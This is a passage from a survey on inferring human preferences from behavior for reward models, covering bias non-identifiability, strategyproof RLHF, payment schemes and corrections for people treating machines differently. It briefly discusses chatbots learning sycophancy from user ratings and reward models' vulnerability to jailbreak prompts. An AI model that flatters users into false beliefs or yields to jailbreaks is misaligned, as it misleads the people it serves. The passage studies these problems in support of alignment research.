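Biechy and colleagues proved that developers cannot detect some user biases, no matter how long they watch the user. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability that the user has to learn. The user follows a standard strategy called Thompson sampling. Before each choice, they draw a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest one. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

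Now suppose the user notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that really succeed 20% and 60% of the time will seem to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. This user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options do succeed 60% and 80% of the time, provided that both start with the same beliefs. No method that uses only the choices can tell the two users apart better than chance. In simulations with up to 800 choices, the classifiers tested were right 50% of the time.

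The theorem covers only a fixed bias that doesn't depend on what the user already believes, and an observer who also saw the results could detect that bias. In this example, the bias doesn't change which option the user thinks is best, so a developer could still identify the user's favorite. The researchers leave open whether passive observation could expose confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against their beliefs, but they show that interventions can. They tested no human users, and they mention strategic behavior as another possible influence on choices but don't model it.

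People who are still learning what they like pose a milder problem, because they make fewer mistakes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they prefer thrillers. If the person's choices become nearly as good as always picking the best option, an observer can learn which option is best, but can't be sure of learning how much better it is than the rest. Someone who always picks thrillers might only slightly prefer them to comedies, or might detest comedies.

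Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can estimate the size of the differences if the learner keeps making mistakes in a known pattern, with small mistakes more common than large ones. The Bradley–Terry model relies on the same principle. If raters never disagreed or made mistakes, their choices would reveal the order of the answers but not how much better one was than another. The method works only if the assumed pattern of errors is correct, and that pattern doesn't include a machine penalty or a wish to influence the system.

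Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer can't separate the two from behavior alone. Someone who keeps £9 of £10 and gives £1 to a machine may want money and be good at getting it, may want to give everything away and consistently do the opposite, or may want nothing and be acting out of habit. Each account fits the behavior perfectly, and so would any other reward function with a suitable planner.

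Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't choose among these accounts by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well. The second account is almost as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the goal and the planner. A realistic account of a person is probably more complicated than any of the three, because it has to specify when each bias appears and how strong it is. They support this conjecture with examples, not a proof.

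People understand one another's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Developers make such assumptions too, often without stating them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) examines systems that learn from several experts while estimating how far to trust each one. The data fit equally well whether the experts are reliable or they are all unreliable and the true ranking is the reverse. The systems resolve this ambiguity by starting with equal trust in everyone, so a reliable majority pulls them toward the right ranking. If most of the experts shared a bias, the same starting point would pull the systems toward that bias.

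Despite the impossibility results, a reward model can learn a lot from behavior given a reasonable assumption, such as that people usually prefer what they choose. But behavior alone can't show whether a choice is a correct report or a lapse, because both produce the same choice in the same situation. To decide which it is, a developer has to ask people, change the situation or make a judgment.

### Which kinds of data are affected

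The main objection to applying this to chatbots is that raters usually judge what a model produces rather than play against it. In the choice model, someone who compares two answers gives up nothing and has nothing to share, so b and c are zero and w drops out. If the rater also has no wish to influence the system, only noise and their judgment of quality remain. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of data.

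| Kind of data | Caring less about machines | Trying to influence the system | Other errors that many people may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons | Rarely matters | Unlikely unless raters have a stake in the result | Strain or carelessness, favoring agreement |
| Users' ratings | May reduce courtesy | Likely if the product adapts to the user | Using praise as a message, favoring their own views |
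| Other user behavior | Makes messages blunter | Likely if users know which signals count | Keeping work they haven't checked |
| Shared tasks | Directly affects choices | Likely if the machine keeps learning | Wrong expectations about the machine |

The objection is largely right for paid comparisons, where the remaining problems have little to do with machines as partners. Careless raters have a low k, which shrinks every reward gap but doesn't change the order of the answers. If k fell by half, a 75% preference would become a 63% preference. A shared taste for agreeable answers is worse because it can change the order. The exception is when the answers concern how to treat machines. Raters who compare two proposals for splitting money between a person and an AI would apply the weights they themselves give to each one's payoff.

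Users who rate answers in a product wrote the request themselves, so they have a stake in the answer, and their rating may affect future answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward sycophancy more than independent raters would, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater may not hold that belief. This is plausible and would help explain the GPT-4o episode, but the researchers have not tested it. If they are right, in-product ratings would be better evidence than paid comparisons of what users enjoy, but worse evidence of what is true.

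The objection applies less clearly to behavior that users don't intend as a rating. A programmer deciding whether to accept a suggestion wants working code and is worse off accepting a bad one, so they have good reason to choose honestly. But checking the code takes time, so the reward model may learn only what passes a quick inspection.

The objection fails in shared tasks. A driver who cuts in front of a self-driving car or a player who keeps all the money is deciding how much to take at the expense of the machine or whoever it serves, not judging the machine's output, so w directly affects the choice. Expectations also affect it, since a driver may cut in only because they are sure the car will brake. Demonstrations are an exception among these tasks. Someone who guides a robot arm through a task usually wants the robot to succeed, so the demonstration may be exaggerated but is unlikely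 to be selfish.

Such data could become more common as AI agents buy, sell and negotiate for people. If a shop's AI agent haggles with customers, its logs will contain offers made to a machine, but the losses will fall on a business the customers never see. If a company used those logs to learn what customers consider a fair price, it would also need records of similar customers bargaining with human staff to find out how much harder they bargain with machines.

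## Raters who misreport to get their way

If some people choose their feedback for its effect on the system, a developer can try to change the training method so that doing this no longer benefits them. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The theory assumes that raters know what they want and will misreport their preferences to get it.

### Why averaging invites exaggeration

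Suppose five raters state how much weight a chatbot should give to warmth, and their honest answers are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.46, which the last rater finds too low. This rater could raise the average to 0.9 by reporting 3.1, or to 2.08 by reporting 9. The median, or middle value, would stay at 0.4 in both cases.

Taking the median of the reports means nobody can gain by lying. A rater who wants more than 0.4 can't raise the median by claiming to want even more, and claiming to want less could only lower it. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly the fifth rater feels. Capping the reports before averaging them also helps. With a maximum of 1, the fifth rater could raise the average only to 0.48.

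Raters who compare pairs of answers rather than score them can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. Someone who would honestly choose the warmer answer 60% of the time can choose it 99% of the time. In a reward model fitted to that rater alone, this increases the gap between the two answers' rewards from 0.41 to 4.60.

Pooling all the raters into one reward model limits this but allows another kind of misreporting. Standard RLHF implicitly follows a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an answer's score depends on how many comparisons it wins. Say three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone compares every pair once, A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two B supporters falsely claim to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 wins and B comes first.

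The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate, such as picking the answer that beats every other one head to head. Under that rule A would still win here, by three votes to two against each rival. But no reasonable voting rule is completely safe from manipulation, so a different lie would work in some other case.

### How one rater can spoil the result

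Kleine Buening and colleagues analyze this kind of misreporting in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of k raters compares n pairs of answers chosen in advance. A rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as warmth or length, and each rater has their own weights, θ. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their true weights, while a strategic rater answers as if they had different ones. The developer wants the system with the highest social welfare, meaning the average reward across raters.

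A training method is strategyproof if the following holds for every rater, every false list of weights θ′, and anything the other raters might report:

rater's expected reward after answering honestly ≥ rater's expected reward after answering as if their weights were θ′

The rater's true weights determine the reward on both sides. The method is ε-strategyproof if a rater can gain at most a small amount ε by lying.

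Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences fail this test. One maximizes the raters' total reward. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for warmth, while B scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for warmth. The first rater cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the method picks A if both report honestly. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

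The loss can be much worse. Suppose four raters give accuracy a weight of 0.25 each, and a fifth cares only about humor. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and zero for everything else. Answer B scores 0.1 for humor and 0.995 for rhyme, which nobody cares about. If the fifth rater claims to give rhyme a weight of 1, B appears to total 0.995 and beats A's 0.99, although its true total is 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the humor score smaller still to show that a single liar can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare.

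This example is a worst case. The lie works because the other four raters care only mildly about accuracy, so one person claiming the maximum weight can outvote them. If each of them gave accuracy a weight of 1, the lie would fail. The liar also has to know what the others want and find a feature that only the right answer has.

### Why no method can be perfect

The proof that this problem has no general solution relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. Under the theorem, any voting rule that can produce at least three different winners and never rewards lying must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favorite always wins.

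Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a small training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer and each voter becomes a rater, whose reward is 1 for their favorite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and close to 0 for the rest. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule. It must therefore, by the theorem, either always follow the same rater or only choose between the same two answers.

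Both methods can choose badly. Suppose the dictator's favorite is A, with B a close second, while the other four raters love B and place no value on A. The method picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth almost 5. A method that only considers two answers may have to choose between two that nobody wants.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't solve the problem. If five raters each have a different favorite but share a second choice, the lottery always picks an answer that pleases only one of them, even though the second choice would please everybody.

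So no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 20% with five raters and 1% with a hundred. These figures are for the worst-case pattern of preferences, which a developer shouldn't expect. If raters mostly agree, following any one of them works well. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two possible answers, because a majority vote then gives nobody a reason to lie.

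### The pessimistic median

To get around the impossibility result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the kinds of problem they consider. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data make plausible.
3. Take the median across raters, one feature at a time, for every combination of plausible weights. This gives a set of plausible medians.
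4. Score each possible system by the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians.
5. Choose the system with the highest score.

The fourth step is the pessimistic one. It avoids systems that look good only because there is little data about them.

The main assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently. The best system then has as much of a feature as possible if its median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. So a rater can gain only by changing the sign of a median, and exaggeration can't do that, for the same reason that the fifth rater couldn't move the median above 0.4. But real features are often linked. A chatbot can seldom make an answer both shorter and more complete. When it has to trade one off against the other, the size of each weight matters as well as its sign, so raters may again gain by exaggerating.

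If the developer knew the raters' reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. Estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, which leaves a small incentive to lie. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from lying ≤ C × κ × √[(d + ln(k/δ)) / n]

Here d is the number of features, C is a constant, and κ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the features poorly. If each rater makes four times as many comparisons, the limit on the gain falls by about half.

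The second guarantee concerns welfare. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the method falls short of the best possible average reward by at most about

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this term from growing, which means eight times as much data in total. The method would therefore suit a small team of paid raters better than millions of users who each press a button once or twice.

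The proof of the welfare guarantee also assumes that the median approaches the average as more raters join. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 40% of people give warmth a weight of 1 and 60% give it −0.1. The average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many people the developer asks. The method would remove warmth from the chatbot, although people would be better off with it on average.

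### When ordinary pooling is enough

More recent work is more favorable to standard RLHF. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. This requires the training questions to match those the model gets in use. If raters also always pick the answer they prefer, pooled RLHF is strategyproof, because voting for the answer they like less only makes the model more likely to choose it.

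This is consistent with the example in which two raters buried answer A. There, training picked a single winner from the total scores, so a false vote for C over A helped B. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat every question as a separate choice between two answers, which the model makes with some randomness, so a rater can't gain on one pair by lying about another. Their result would fail if further training pushed the model to give the top-scoring answer nearly every time. It also weakens if raters waver, since someone who honestly picks A 60% of the time could gain influence by always picking it.

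Picking a rater at random belongs to a family of strategyproof rules that hold a separate vote on each question and count only the direction of each person's preference. These rules share the median's weakness. If a few people care intensely about something and most lean slightly the other way, following a random rater can lose nearly all of the possible welfare.

The researchers applied the rule to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. It lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because the pattern behind the worst case didn't occur in these datasets. However, the calculation measures the welfare lost when the rule is applied to the preferences in existing data, not whether people who wanted to manipulate the result would answer honestly.

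### Charging for influence or rewarding accuracy

Payments can make lying unprofitable without restricting the voting rule. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share one model and its training costs. They prove that without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for instance by pretending to value its least favorite answers even less than it does. Their solution adapts a well-known rule from auction theory, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism:

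a group's payment = other groups' welfare if it had stayed out − other groups' welfare now

If the others would have had 10 without the group and have 8 with it, the group pays 2. A lie that gains the group 1 but leaves the others with 3 less raises the group's payment by 3, so the group ends up 2 worse off. Honest reports already lead to the highest total, so no lie can gain a group more than the others lose.

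To calculate each group's payment, the developer has to do an extra training run to find out what the model would have been like without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that take less computation, such as stopping these runs early. In simulations with the language model Llama 2, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Exaggerating helped a group get its way, but the payments canceled out the benefit. The simulations covered two simple kinds of lie and involved no human raters.

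*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) applies the same idea to individual raters, who report how likely they are to prefer each answer. In its example, one rater gives answer A 60% and all the others give it 20%. With honest reports, the combined figure is 33%. If the first rater claims 87% instead, the combined figure rises to the 60% that rater wanted. But the example uses a rule that is unusually easy to manipulate, which takes the lowest figure anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to total 100%. With a plain average of five raters, the same lie would raise the figure only from 28% to 33%.

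Companies usually pay raters rather than charge them, but they could still use such a scheme by offering a fixed fee and deducting the harm to others. The fee wouldn't change raters' incentives because it doesn't depend on their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment methods for questions without a checkable answer, including the "Bayesian truth serum", which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

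Another approach gives accurate raters more influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, show that simply averaging the reports never identifies the most accurate rater. In a longer treatment, Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, have raters report a probability, and the system later learns the true answer, coded as 0 or 1. It then updates each rater's weight:

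new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

α controls how fast weights fall. Suppose a driver thinks a road has a 60% chance of congestion. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.33, so overstating the risk reduces the driver's expected influence in later rounds. Over T rounds, the system's total error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most an amount proportional to √T, so the average excess per round shrinks toward zero as T grows. The median doesn't have this guarantee, because it gives an expert no more influence than anyone else.

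In a test, Hao and Duan trained the small language model GPT-2 to tell whether radio channels were busy, and their method outperformed the alternatives, including the median. The reports came from radio receivers, though, and could be checked afterward because each channel was either busy or idle. There is no such fact to check when raters compare two condolence letters. The proof also assumes that raters want influence for its own sake. A rater who cares about the final model might build a good record on easy questions and then use it to give a lie more weight.

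| Approach | Why lying doesn't pay | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median | Extreme reports don't move the median | Many comparisons from each rater, features that can vary independently |
| Separate vote on each question | Strength of preference doesn't count | Training questions that match those in use |
| Payments | Raters pay for the harm they do to others | Power to charge raters, extra training runs |
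| Accuracy weights | Lying reduces later influence | Correct answers, repeated reports from the same people |

### Whether real raters would bother

These proofs show when raters would gain by lying, but there is little direct evidence of how often people who rate AI outputs actually lie. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon's online labor market lied in screening questions, for example about their background or the devices they owned, to get into better-paid tasks. So some paid workers lie for money, but these studies don't show that they lie about which answer they prefer in order to change a model.

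Most paid raters have little reason to misreport their preferences to steer a model, because they may never use it. They gain more by working fast and keeping their access to work. If a company judges raters by how often they agree with one another, they also gain by guessing what the majority will say. Hao and Duan prove that a common method of estimating reliability from agreement creates this incentive. This probably leads to too much conformity, whereas the theory of strategyproof RLHF mainly addresses exaggeration. Raters with strong political views or a stake in a particular company seem more likely to steer a model deliberately.

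Ordinary users do care about the product, but they seldom know how a company combines their feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", and few chatbot users understand it. In Treiman and colleagues' consent experiment, most participants didn't read how an AI would use their answers. People can still act on a rough guess, as the music listeners did when they managed their likes and skips.

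One user among millions also has almost nothing to gain by misreporting. In the group of five, changing a report from 0.9 to 9 raised the average by 1.62. Among a million raters, the same lie would raise it by about 0.000008. An honest report has just as little effect, so carelessness is the more likely problem.

A small group of users can still shift the average if they coordinate. If 10,000 of the million told that lie together, the average would rise by 0.08. A small group can also matter on a specialized topic, where a few enthusiasts may supply most of the ratings.

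### Differences that honest reporting leaves in place

Strategyproof methods give people no reason to misreport the preferences they have at the time, but they don't correct for preferences that differ because the other party is a machine. Someone who shares less with a machine than with a person, without thinking about training, isn't misreporting, so removing the incentive to lie wouldn't change how much they share.

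The median doesn't prevent this either. Suppose the five numbers from the first example measure generosity, and each rater is 0.1 less generous toward a machine. The average falls from 0.46 to 0.36 and the median from 0.4 to 0.3. The median is robust to one extreme report, but not to a shift that all the raters share. Payments wouldn't remove the shift, because they make people report their preferences honestly without changing those preferences. Accuracy weights would need a correct answer to how generous a person should be, which no sensor can provide.

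The training experiments fit the theory only partly. Treiman and colleagues' participants gave up money even when they had nothing to gain from how the AI behaved. The theory also implies that people whose choices make up less of the training data should misreport less, since they have less to gain from it. In Klockmann and colleagues' games, these people chose more selfishly, but a strategyproof method would treat both their choices and the others' more generous ones as sincere.

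## Ways to correct reward models, and how well they work

Removing the incentive to lie doesn't correct for people who honestly treat machines worse than they treat people. To correct for this or other distortions in interaction data, a developer can collect the data differently, model how people produced it, test users directly, or rely less on behavior. Most of these ideas have more support from theory or small games than from trained AI systems.

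### Collecting different data

The simplest change is to tell people who gains or loses from their choices. A shop whose AI agent haggles with customers could tell them that any discount comes out of the owner's income. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, having a human beneficiary closed about 70% of the gap between how participants treated machines and how they treated people. The message has to be explicit, because Fu and colleagues' participants offered no more when they had to work out that another person might receive the AI's points. The effect may also wear off, since Spanish players who repeatedly faced the same machine exploited it even though it played on a person's behalf. Shops also have a motive to exaggerate the owner's hardship.

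A second change is to make each person's influence clear. Klockmann and colleagues recommend giving people explicit responsibility for what an algorithm learns, and suggest that companies remind employees that ethics matters in every decision, much as every vote counts in an election. But if a million people supply the data, an honest company would have to tell each of them that their influence is tiny. Telling raters their exact share probably wouldn't help either, because dictators were more generous only when they were the sole source of data. A developer could instead train a separate model on each rater's choices and combine the models later, though raters who knew the models would be combined might feel no more responsible.

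A developer could also ask raters what one person should offer another, instead of logging what customers offer a bot. This avoids the machine penalty, but the raters give up nothing by being generous, so they may recommend larger offers than they would make themselves.

Finally, a developer could vary what raters know about their partner by randomly pairing half of them with people and half with machines, and truthfully telling each rater which kind they have. If both groups chose alike, the developer could ignore partner type. If they didn't, the difference would measure the penalty, but it wouldn't show which group's choices to use.

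The case for all four changes is inferred from behavioral experiments. The experimenters did not train a chatbot on the improved data and check whether it treated people better.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that changing a rater's task changes the data. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, they tried to make people's comparisons fit the formula a reward model assumes, instead of changing the formula to fit people. Their raters compared short clips of a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose one vehicle collects two coins in three moves while driving away from the goal, and another spends three moves driving straight toward it. The first scores −1 and the second −3. Someone who adds up points will prefer the first clip, while someone who judges the driving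 may prefer the second. If the developer assumes raters use one of these rules when they use the other, the reward model will learn the wrong rewards.

The researchers tried showing raters the numbers that a formula uses, training them to apply it, and changing only the wording of the question. The first two methods brought raters' comparisons close to whichever formula the researchers chose. Rewording the question had a clear effect only for some formulas in some settings. Showing the numbers is impractical, since a developer who had them wouldn't need to learn them. Training is practical, but in a follow-up experiment, raters who had to apply their training in a new domain did not follow one of the formulas at all, perhaps because the task was too tiring.

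The same approach could reduce the machine penalty, for example by training raters to count a machine's payoff as if it were a person's. But the data would then reflect the developer's instructions. In the vehicle game this was harmless, because the game already had a correct score.

Strategic users need a different remedy. Cen and colleagues doubt that platforms can remove the strategic part of people's behavior afterward, because people act strategically for many reasons and in many ways. A more flexible model of users can also backfire. If a user benefits from the platform misinterpreting their behavior, a model that corrects the error may lead them to behave even less naturally.

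Cen and colleagues instead propose a trustworthy algorithm, which they define as one where users gain nothing by acting strategically and do reasonably well by acting naturally. For example, someone might like junk videos in one mood and healthier ones in another. This person has a reason to keep two accounts if the algorithm can represent only one taste, but can just click on what they want if it recognizes both moods. This is a sensible goal for a product that serves the user, but it is harder to reach when the machine bargains on someone else's behalf, because the user then gains from misleading it.

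### Recording who the partner was

A developer who can't change how the data are generated can still record whether the partner in each choice was a person or a machine. To use this information, the developer can adapt Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer's reward depends on both the answer and the rater's state, such as stress. Partner type can replace the rater's state.

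Since only differences between rewards matter, the correction applies to the generous option alone:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = r(generous) − r(selfish) − d × m

Here P is the probability of choosing the generous option, and m is 1 if the partner is a machine and 0 if it is a person. The offset d is the size of the machine penalty in log-odds. To use the formula, a developer would take these steps:

1. Collect a small sample in which people face the same choices with human partners.
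2. Estimate d by comparing this sample with the choices made with machines.
3. Fit the reward model to all the data, with d in place.
4. Set m to 0 when the system needs to know how people want to treat one another.

In Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated 56% of the time with people and 49% of the time with ChatGPT. In log-odds, these rates are 0.24 and −0.04, so the difference, d, is 0.28. A developer who knew only d and the rate with ChatGPT could add 0.28 to −0.04 to recover the rate with people.

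That result is guaranteed, because the offset came from the same two numbers. A fairer test is to apply it to the same participants' other decisions. In the stag hunt it works well, raising the 70% cooperation rate with ChatGPT to 76%, which is the rate with people. In the trust game it raises the share who sent money from 62% to 68%, but the share was 74% when a person decided. The correction closes only half of that gap, so an offset from one task can't simply be reused for another.

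The matched sample also can't be very small. Even if a developer had unlimited data on machine partners, 100 choices with human partners would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.39 around the offset, which is wider than the offset. With 1,000 choices, the interval would shrink to about ±0.12.

A larger problem is that the penalty may differ between groups. Suppose people in two countries cooperate with one another equally often, but only those in country B treat machines worse. A developer who pools equal amounts of data from both countries estimates an average offset of 0.28 and uses it everywhere.

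| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with people | 56% | 56% |
| True offset | 0 | 0.56 |
| Cooperation with machines | 56% | 42% |
| Estimate after adding 0.28 | 63% | 49% |

Without the correction, the developer's estimate would have been right for country A and 14 points too low for country B. With it, the estimate is 7 points too high for A and 7 points too low for B. A system that always took the more likely action would still defect in country B. The two estimates average 56%, so checking the pooled data would not reveal these errors.

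The example is plausible. In Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the offset was about zero in Japan and 0.5 in the United States, though that difference could be due to chance. A separate offset for each country would solve the problem, but each offset would need its own matched sample, and the same problem could arise with age groups or occupations.

The groups being compared also have to be similar apart from partner type. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines what happens when a user's objective affects both what they ask and which answer they prefer. Such a user's choices don't show how they would judge answers to other kinds of requests. Similarly, if customers with large orders tend to bargain with human staff and those with small orders with a bot, the estimated offset will partly reflect order size. Assigning customers to partners at random avoids this.

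Even then, an offset is the right correction only if people care less about machines. If they instead choose less carefully when dealing with machines, their log-odds shrink toward zero rather than shift. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models this kind of effect by multiplying rewards by a number that depends on the rater's circumstances. If the number is negative, the rater tends to choose the worse answer. A developer who doesn't know whether partner type shifts people's preferences or makes their choices less careful has to estimate both effects, which requires data on more varied choices.

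### Missing information and disagreement

Interaction data often omits who the partner was or what else influenced a choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. In the paper's example, a college admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else.

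Suppose that 80 of 100 users each lose 1 unit of value from seeing this information and the other 20 each gain 20. Showing it adds 320 units in total, but the answer without it wins 80% of the comparisons. A standard reward model ranks answers by how often they win, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal which answer has the higher average value, even with unlimited data. They can when hidden context adds the same pattern of random variation to every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because a few users care far more about the grant than about most other topics.

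Their partial remedy is to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the model predicts an average score μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and

P(A beats B) = Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a normal distribution. Suppose A's average is 1 point higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win about 92% of the time. If both are 2, it should win only 64% of the time. A large standard deviation suggests that something outside the data affects how people judge the answer.

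The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They hid which instruction each rater had followed and calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together, correctly indicating that information was missing.

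They also tested whether the range of scores could protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The "cautious" versions in the table rank each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, so an answer that is helpful but possibly harmful ranks low.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
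|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a set of fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probabilities for a set of fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from caution. Without it, both new versions scored harmful answers higher more often than the standard model did. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that caution did not reduce accuracy, but both cautious versions matched raters' choices about 2 percentage points less often than the standard model did.

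The method has a more basic limitation with the machine penalty, because it only detects disagreement within a dataset. If half of the choices involved people and half involved machines, the generous options would get wide ranges, and a developer might investigate. If every choice involved a machine, the penalty would cause no disagreement, so the method would miss it.

Later methods describe disagreement in more detail. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes the data come from several hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, and lets the mix of groups depend on the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's rewards from a few of their choices. This could help with a penalty that varies between individuals, provided some of those choices involve human partners. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether raters who disagree have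 lasting differences, since a forced choice between two answers also hides responses such as "no preference". An "about equal" button is a simple way to record some of these responses.

### Treating people as teachers

Another correction is to assume that people choose their actions to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two ways for a robot to interpret a demonstration. A literal robot assumes the person is just pursuing their goal, while a pedagogic robot assumes the person picked an informative example.

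Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on grass. At first, it considers it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden. Someone who is just walking uses the pavement half the time if grass is allowed and every time if it isn't. If the robot sees a person on the pavement and takes this literally, assuming the person is just walking, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. Someone who is teaching would walk on the grass whenever it was allowed, to show the robot that it was. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, therefore concludes from the same walk that grass is certainly forbidden. If the person was just walking, the robot should be only 67% sure.

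Milli and Dragan prove that a robot never does better by mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher than by mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person. The proof assumes that the person and the robot have the same goal, and that people who teach do at least as well as people who don't when working with a robot that assumes no one is teaching.

They then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people in a 2016 study by Ho and colleagues. Participants had walked across colored tiles, either just to earn points or also to show someone else which colors were safe. As expected, the pedagogic robot was less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. The literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant.

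One reason is that people who intend to teach don't always act like the teacher model. It fit only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about 10 points to 90%. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must have departed from the teacher model in other ways too.

A more accurate model of people, which treated what they do as a mix of teaching and ordinary behavior, did not help the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict people's actions better and still infer their goals worse. The example depends on treating two goals as equally common when two-thirds of the data come from people with one of them. With the right proportions, the better predictor also infers goals better. But developers seldom know how common each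 goal is, so the warning still matters in practice.

These results favor the literal reading for demonstrations but not for praise. Ho and colleagues' virtual dogs learned the whole task from praise only when they treated it as a comment on their behavior.

### When a wrong correction is worse than none

Researchers need to know what people really want to measure how much a wrong model of human error matters, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose goals and errors they had chosen. When the simulated people made systematic errors but the learner assumed random ones, the learner could end up further from their true goals than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess.

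A short-sighted person might walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes they considered both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much larger. In many cases, the learner did much better when it assumed the right kind of error, even if it got the strength wrong. This is a reason to include an offset for the machine penalty even if its size is uncertain, provided that the penalty really exists in that group. In country A, which had none, adding 0.28 made a correct estimate wrong.

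Systematic errors can be useful to a learner that models them. In a simulation of merging into traffic, drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their goals, so their behavior revealed about half of the missing information about those goals. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much alike whatever their goals, and revealed almost nothing about them.

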